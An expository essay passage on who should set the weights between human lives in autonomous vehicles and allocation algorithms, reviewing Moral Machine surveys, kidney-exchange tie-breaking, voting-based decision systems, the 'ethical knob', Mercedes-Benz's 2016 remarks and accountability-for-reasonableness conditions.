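The Moral Machine did not let people answer that a car should treat both groups equally. *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* (Bigman and Gray, 2020) tested whether offering that answer changed the results. Of its 2,352 participants in the United States and Britain, half had to choose which group the car should save, and the rest could also choose to treat both groups' lives equally. In the comparison of men and women, 87.7% of those who had to pick a group saved women, while 97.9% of those offered equal treatment chose it. About 80% of those offered equal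 treatment chose it in the comparison of children and elderly people.

The Moral Machine team replied that the wording made equality too attractive, because the first two options mentioned killing while the third mentioned only equal treatment. It suggested that the third option could equally describe a car that "indiscriminately" kills children and elderly people, which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second study, where the third option was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for that option was still 92.6% for sex and 84.7% for social status. But on half of the questions, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

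The team also had unpublished data from visitors who, after their 13 decisions, had used sliders to show how much each factor should matter. Putting a slider in the middle meant treating both groups equally. Among 585,531 users, the strong preference for the young remained. The preference for people of higher status disappeared, and most of the weak preferences, such as the one for women, came out closest to equality. The sliders aren't neutral either, because each started at a position the website had estimated from the visitor's earlier forced choices, so someone who had repeatedly spared children would have found the age slider already set towards the young.

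The two teams' evidence agrees that people don't want cars to consider sex or social status, whatever they choose when forced to. The evidence on age conflicts, and the answer depends on how researchers ask. Forced choices put to language models have the same problem. In a third study by Bigman and Gray, 89.9% preferred a car that considers only features of the situation, such as the number of people, over one that also considers who those people are. This is the best evidence that a ban like the European one would be popular, at least among Americans.

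### Weights for kidney patients

In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020) measured public opinion and put the resulting weights into a working algorithm. A kidney exchange lets patients swap donors when their own willing donor has an incompatible blood or tissue type. Suppose Carla could swap donors with either Anna or Ben, but not both. Two patients get a kidney in either case, so maximising the number of transplants doesn't determine whether Anna or Ben has to wait.

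The researchers first asked 100 people which characteristics a kidney policy morally ought to consider and which it ought not to. People named age 80 times as something to consider and 10 times as something to ignore, although the researchers had given age as an example. Health-related behaviour and general health came next. Most people did not consider race an acceptable factor.

Then 289 others, recruited online, compared the eight kinds of patient that Dickerson and colleagues later put to language models, in all 28 possible pairs. Rare drinking meant one drink a month before the diagnosis, and frequent drinking meant five a day. The researchers turned the answers into scores with a standard formula:

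probability of choosing A over B = A's score ÷ (A's score + B's score)

| Age | Drinking | Skin cancer in remission | How often people chose this patient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Rare | No | 94% | 1.000 |
| 30 | Rare | Yes | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30 | Frequent | No | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70 | Rare | No | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30 | Frequent | Yes | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70 | Rare | Yes | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70 | Frequent | No | 24% | 0.011 |
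| 70 | Frequent | Yes | 6% | 0.003 |

The scores measure how reliably people pick one patient over another, not the value of each patient's life. If everybody thought that a 30-year-old's claim was very slightly stronger, everybody would choose the 30-year-old, and the ratio between the scores would be enormous. Reading the scores as the value of lives would have the absurd result that one patient from the top row counts for about 14 from the fourth row, who differ only in age, and for more than 350 from the last.

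Freedman and colleagues avoided this mistake by using the scores only to break ties. Their algorithm first finds the largest number of transplants it can arrange, then chooses the plan with the highest total score among those that reach that number. It never gives up a transplant to favour a preferred patient, so Anna's age matters only because she and Ben cannot both have a match.

Although the weights were used only to break ties, they had a large effect in simulations covering five years. Both the standard and the adapted algorithm found a match for about 62% of patients. The standard one matched all eight types of patient at roughly the same rate, while the adapted one matched the most preferred type nearly twice as often as the least preferred. Almost all of the difference fell on patients who were already hard to match because they had type O blood or a donor with type AB.

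When the researchers replaced the scores with evenly spaced numbers from 1 down to 0.993, keeping the same order, the results barely changed. An exchange that uses weights only to break ties can therefore ask the public for a ranking, which is much easier to get than numerical weights. The researchers don't recommend using their own scores in a real exchange, which would need finer age groups and advice from patients, donors and surgeons.

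### Letting a predicted vote decide

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, proposed to automate such decisions more fully. They used about 18.25 million comparisons by 1.3 million Moral Machine visitors, in four steps:

1. People compare pairs of outcomes.
2. Software estimates the weights that best explain each person's answers.
3. It combines everyone's weights into one model of the public.
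4. When a car faces a dilemma, it predicts how the public would vote on the available options and follows the result.

The car would use this only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter. The researchers also proved that, under their statistical assumptions, all common voting rules accept the option with the highest average score. The car can therefore score each outcome by multiplying its features by weights and adding the results, much as other planners do, instead of simulating a million votes just before a crash.

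Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) showed in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* that setting the weights by averaging people's preferences gives minorities less influence than their share of the population. They imagined a population of two groups whose members agree among themselves about what matters. The minority's influence shrinks as its values diverge from the majority's. By their formula, if a minority of 30% agrees with the majority in half of all cases, it gets its way in about 26% of the disputes. If the groups agree in only a sixth of cases, it gets its way in about 13%.

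That assumes people answer honestly. If each group can exaggerate, the majority can push the average in any direction it likes, and in any stable outcome it wins every dispute. Feffer and colleagues discuss picking one person at random and following that person's preferences. This would give a 30% minority its way 30% of the time and remove the reason to exaggerate, but it would also sometimes let a bigot's preferences decide who lives.

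A system that takes its weights from a poll can encode the respondents' prejudices. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) objects that people's preferences are facts about them, which may reflect prejudice instead of equality or justice. It also notes that the Moral Machine did not ask about race or ethnicity. Bigman and Gray suggest that if it had, the answers might have revealed a racial bias, and nobody would have taken this as a reason to build racist cars. The website's designers had already made a moral judgment by leaving race out. Freedman and colleagues made that stage explicit by asking which characteristics should count before asking how much. But 100 online respondents are a weak safeguard for a minority, and a court or a constitution protects minorities better.

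### The same person on another day

Anyone who sets the weights by poll also assumes that people would give the same answers a week later. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had people choose between kidney patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 choices, and some pairs appeared in every session with the patients and their details in a different order.

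When one patient was clearly better placed, people gave the same answer more than 99% of the time. They were less consistent on controversial pairs. In one, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, had an elderly dependant and was underweight. The second would gain 20 years, would work twice as many hours afterwards and was obese. People split 53 to 47, and on average each person went against their own usual choice about 14% of the time. Of the 52 people in the larger study, 47 changed their answer to at least one repeated pair.

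Carelessness doesn't seem to explain why people changed their answers. They took longer when they departed from their usual choice, and they changed their minds most often when their own priorities ranked the two patients almost equally.

The researchers also trained a separate model on each session and compared the models' predictions across all possible pairs. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of two different people. Some disagreement was unavoidable with so little data. Even models trained on the choices of a perfectly consistent rule made the same prediction for only 89% of pairs.

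If the changes are random, they should mostly cancel out in a large survey, so they are a weak objection to using the average of a million people's answers. They are a stronger objection to copying one person. If a hospital trained a model on answers its chief surgeon gave in a single afternoon, it would make policy out of close decisions that the surgeon might have answered differently on another day.

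### Owners and the ethical knob

*The Ethical Knob* (2017), by the legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor, is the main proposal for letting individuals decide. Passengers would set a dial in the car to altruistic, impartial or egoistic. In a more precise version, the passenger would use the dial to give their own life a weight between 0 and 1, and other people's lives would get the remainder.

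Suppose a passenger gives their own life a weight of 0.6, leaving 0.4 for a pedestrian. Swerving has a 50% chance of killing the passenger, and staying on course has a 90% chance of killing the pedestrian. The weighted risk is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.30 for swerving and 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36 for staying, so the car swerves. If the pedestrian's risk were 70%, the weighted risk of staying would fall to 0.28 and the car would stay on course, although a car that weighted both lives equally would still swerve.

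Their argument for the dial is mostly legal. A driver who saves their own life at a pedestrian's expense can often plead necessity, because the law doesn't demand that people sacrifice themselves. A programmer who makes the same choice isn't in danger and may have no such defence. The dial would return the decision to the passenger, whose life is at stake. When the passenger is not at risk, as when the car must hit either several pedestrians or one, the setting would have no effect and the car would minimise deaths.

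The extreme settings are hard to defend. If a passenger counts their own life as worth 99 times anyone else's, the car will accept a pedestrian's certain death to spare the passenger a 2% risk of dying. Contissa and colleagues accept that the law would have to limit selfishness and that insurers should charge more for it. They also say a manufacturer could be liable for a dial that allows illegal settings. European Union rules would now remove the selfish half of the dial, because a car may not rank outsiders below its occupants, but passengers could still choose to be altruistic.

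Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller argue for one mandatory setting that minimises harm to everybody. They think that personal settings would produce a prisoner's dilemma, in which each person does what is best for themselves and all end up worse off. Suppose an egoistic setting lowers your own risk of death by 2 in a million a year and raises the risk to other people by 6 in a million in total. With invented figures, your annual risk in a million would be:

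| | Everyone else impartial | Everyone else egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| You choose impartial | 10 | 16 |
| You choose egoistic | 8 | 14 |

You are safer with the egoistic setting whatever the others choose. But if everyone chooses it, everyone's risk is 14 instead of 10. A mandatory setting prevents this, much as a speed limit does. The argument depends on egoistic settings harming others more than they help the passenger. The simulations described earlier, in which cars gave up a little of their own safety and other road users gained more, suggest that this is often true. The argument is even stronger for people who never travel by car, because they face the extra danger from other people's settings and get none of the protection.

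*No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles* rejects both personal and mandatory settings and defends having none. But a vehicle's planner has to rank its possible paths even without an ethics setting, so it still contains somebody's weights.

### Approving of a car but not buying it

Opinion surveys support the idea of a prisoner's dilemma. *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016) reports six online surveys of Americans conducted in 2015. In the first, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. About 23% approved when the sacrifice would save only one pedestrian.

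When people imagined riding with a family member, they said they were less likely to buy a car that minimised deaths than one that always protected its passengers. The median ratings were 19 and 50 on a 100-point scale. In the last survey, the median likelihood of buying a car was 59 if the government left it unregulated and 21 if the government required it to minimise deaths.

Bonnefon and colleagues worried that requiring impartial cars could increase deaths by keeping people in ordinary cars. Suppose human drivers cause 10,000 deaths a year, self-protective cars would prevent 90% of them, and impartial cars 91%. If half of all drivers switch to self-protective cars, 5,500 people die. If the government requires impartial cars and only 45% switch, 5,905 die. Even a fall from 50% to 49% would outweigh the benefit of impartial cars.

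This is a serious argument for caution, but it relies on what people said about cars that nobody could buy yet. Bonnefon and colleagues warned that early attitudes to a new public issue might not last. The argument also assumes that passengers own their cars. Someone who orders a driverless taxi is unlikely to ask how its planner weighs pedestrians, so a fleet operator could adopt an impartial rule and lose few customers. If the danger is slow adoption, a government can subsidise impartial cars instead of allowing ones that favour their passengers.

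### What Mercedes-Benz said and took back

The "Mercedes rule" comes from remarks by Christoph von Hugo, who managed the company's driver assistance and safety systems. At the 2016 Paris Motor Show, he told *Car and Driver* that if a car can be sure of saving only one person, it should "save the one in the car". *Mercedes-Benz's Self-Driving Cars Would Choose Passenger Lives Over Bystanders* (Morris, 2016) reports his reasoning that crashes are chaotic, and if the car sacrifices its passenger, nobody knows what will happen next to the people it has just avoided.

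That reasoning depends on probability and doesn't require the car to give passengers' lives more weight. Suppose a pedestrian has a 90% chance of dying if the car stays on course. If it swerves, the passenger has a 90% chance of dying, and the pedestrian still has a 30% chance because the wreck may slide into them. Staying leads to 0.9 expected deaths and swerving to 1.2, so a car that gives both lives equal weight should protect the passenger. But a belt, a frame and airbags usually make the passenger more likely to survive, and then the same calculation favours protecting the pedestrian. A fixed rule of protecting passengers first would ignore these differences in risk.

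The company retreated within days. Daimler, then the brand's owner, issued a statement, reprinted in Jalopnik's *Now Mercedes Says Its Driverless Cars Won't Run Over Pedestrians*, saying that the company had been misquoted, that no programmer or machine has the right to judge what one life is worth against another, and that German law forbids favouring one person at another's expense. Daimler promised to follow the law and whatever society found acceptable. *Car and Driver* told Jalopnik it had heard nothing from the company about an error.

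The statement rejects one rule without replacing it. When a car cannot avoid hitting someone, "the highest possible level of safety for all road users" doesn't determine whom it hits.

The Prindle Institute, an ethics centre in Indiana, asked whether company executives should be the ones to put a value on each life. The best reason to say no is that a manufacturer has a conflict of interest. Its customers sit inside the car, while the people most exposed to danger are outside it and have no contract with the manufacturer and no business to take elsewhere. *What should AI see?* (2022) reports that the philosopher Jason Millar reached a similar conclusion from a case in which a child runs in front of a car at the mouth of a tunnel. Millar held that the person in the car should decide, not the engineer, though the child has no more say over a passenger's choice than over a company's.

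Manufacturers still have to consider the weights, because only they can see what a weight does before the car is on the road. Freedman and colleagues argue that AI researchers should be closely involved in setting weights because they can work out the consequences. The lung committee relied on its analysts for this. A car company could likewise tell a regulator how many passengers, cyclists and pedestrians each setting would be likely to kill.

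### Conditions for a fair public decision

A legislature has an advantage over all of these candidates, since pedestrians who will never buy a car can vote. But voters and politicians disagree about age and disability just as philosophers do. Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin looked for a way to make decisions legitimate when people can't agree on the principle. Their account, which they developed in the 1990s for health insurers and called accountability for reasonableness, has four conditions:

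- Publicity: the decision and the reasons for it are open to everyone it affects.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people would accept as relevant to sharing limited resources.
- Appeal: people can challenge a decision, and the institution can revise it in light of new evidence or arguments.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the institution meets the other three.

To satisfy the first condition, an institution has to publish its number and explain why it isn't higher or lower. The American lung score comes close, because the committee published its formulas together with the exercise that led to 20% for children. A language model's implicit weights don't satisfy the condition at all, because nobody had reasons for choosing them, even if a researcher estimates them and a company publishes the estimates.

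The relevance condition easily excludes some weights. No fair-minded pedestrian would accept that a car should protect its passengers first because they paid for it. Nor is popularity a sufficient reason to steer a car towards a 75-year-old, even if several million people clicked in favour of doing so. But fair-minded people take seriously both Alan Williams's case for fair innings and John Harris's case against ranking people by age, so two countries could fully meet the condition and adopt opposite rules on age.

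Nobody can appeal a car's decision in the half-second before a crash. A patient on a waiting list has time to object, although Sarah Meredith had no right to do so under the British liver score. For cars, the nearest substitute is to let injured people and bereaved families challenge the rule afterwards, with access to the car's logs, and to require the company to update every car if they win. Groups that expect the rule to put them at a disadvantage should also be able to object before the software goes on sale. Cyclists' associations and disability organisations could do this on behalf of future victims.

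Enforcing a published rule requires an outsider to check that the software follows it, for example with the paired tests described earlier. The institution must also follow its own procedure. The American transplant board did not do so when it made an emergency change to the lung score in 2025, although the formula was public.

A careful procedure can still produce an unjust weight. A committee could hear everyone, publish its reasons and still decide that disabled people's lives count for less. Daniels and Sabin's conditions therefore work best within limits that the committee can't change. Legislatures and courts are suited to deciding which characteristics must never count, since those limits exist to protect people from majorities, but they are poorly suited to deciding whether children should get 19 or 20 points out of 100. Congress has mostly followed this division, forbidding age adjustments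 and QALY thresholds while leaving agencies to set the remaining figures.

### The case for keeping quiet

The legal scholars Guido Calabresi and Philip Bobbitt gave a reason to doubt that openness is always best. In *Tragic Choices* (1978), they argue that some decisions about who lives force a society to betray a deeply held value, such as the belief that life is priceless. Societies often disguise these choices by letting a jury decide without giving reasons, leaving the matter to doctors' discretion, or pretending that there is no shortage. When people see through one method, society switches to another. The disguise is dishonest, but it lets people keep believing in the value and defend it elsewhere.

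Kidney dialysis is one of their examples. In the early 1960s, a Seattle hospital had too few machines, and an anonymous committee of local citizens chose the patients, considering factors such as their jobs, families and churchgoing. A 1962 *Life* magazine article made the committee notorious. Ten years later, Congress agreed to pay for dialysis for almost everyone who needed it, which ended that tragic choice at great expense.

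The EPA's recent history also fits the pattern. After protests it dropped its discount for older people, and now that it no longer prices deaths from fine particles and ozone, its officials don't have to defend any figure. Training a driving program on human examples similarly lets it make decisions without anyone having to state a rule. But while a jury decides a single case and the next jury may decide differently, a company can copy one network into a million cars.

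The strongest reason for openness about software is that a hidden bias in a widely used program harms people everywhere, in the same direction, until someone notices, while a committee's bias harms only the patients who come before it. Secrecy is also less likely to last with software, because outsiders can run thousands of tests on a program, as bloggers already do with chatbots. A company that has denied weighing lives will then have to explain weights it never defended.

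Calabresi and Bobbitt are right that openness does some harm. A published weight of 0.7 for people over 70 would insult them whenever they read it, even if it never changed a decision. But that harm is partly a reason to choose weights one would not be ashamed to publish. In Seattle, exposure embarrassed the hospital and helped get more people treated.

### Recent attempts to consult the public

AI companies have begun to ask the public about their systems' values. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how OpenAI had about 1,000 people in several countries rank possible replies to contested requests. The company compared their views with its Model Spec and revised the document in some places where they differed. The exercise covered chatbots' behaviour in general, not weights between lives. OpenAI wrote the questions and decided which changes to accept, so the participants were advisers.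 By Daniels and Sabin's standard, the exercise offered some publicity and a chance of revision, but no outside enforcement.

Other researchers reuse old answers instead of collecting new ones. *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots* treats the Moral Machine's country figures as measures of national preference and applies them to robots that run on language models, in dilemmas where nobody dies. One of its three measures is the preference for people of higher status. Moral Machine visitors rejected that preference once they had a slider, so a robot that matched the American or Mexican score would be following a bias that the people it supposedly came from do not endorse.

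Slower methods, such as the public dialogue on severity weights that NICE commissioned in 2025, let people discuss the weights before giving their views. In the Dutch forum on health insurance, some participants changed their minds about age after such discussion. Discussion is expensive, so a regulator could reserve it for questions like age, where quick surveys give conflicting results. Another forty million survey responses would add little on sex and social status, where the surveys already agree.
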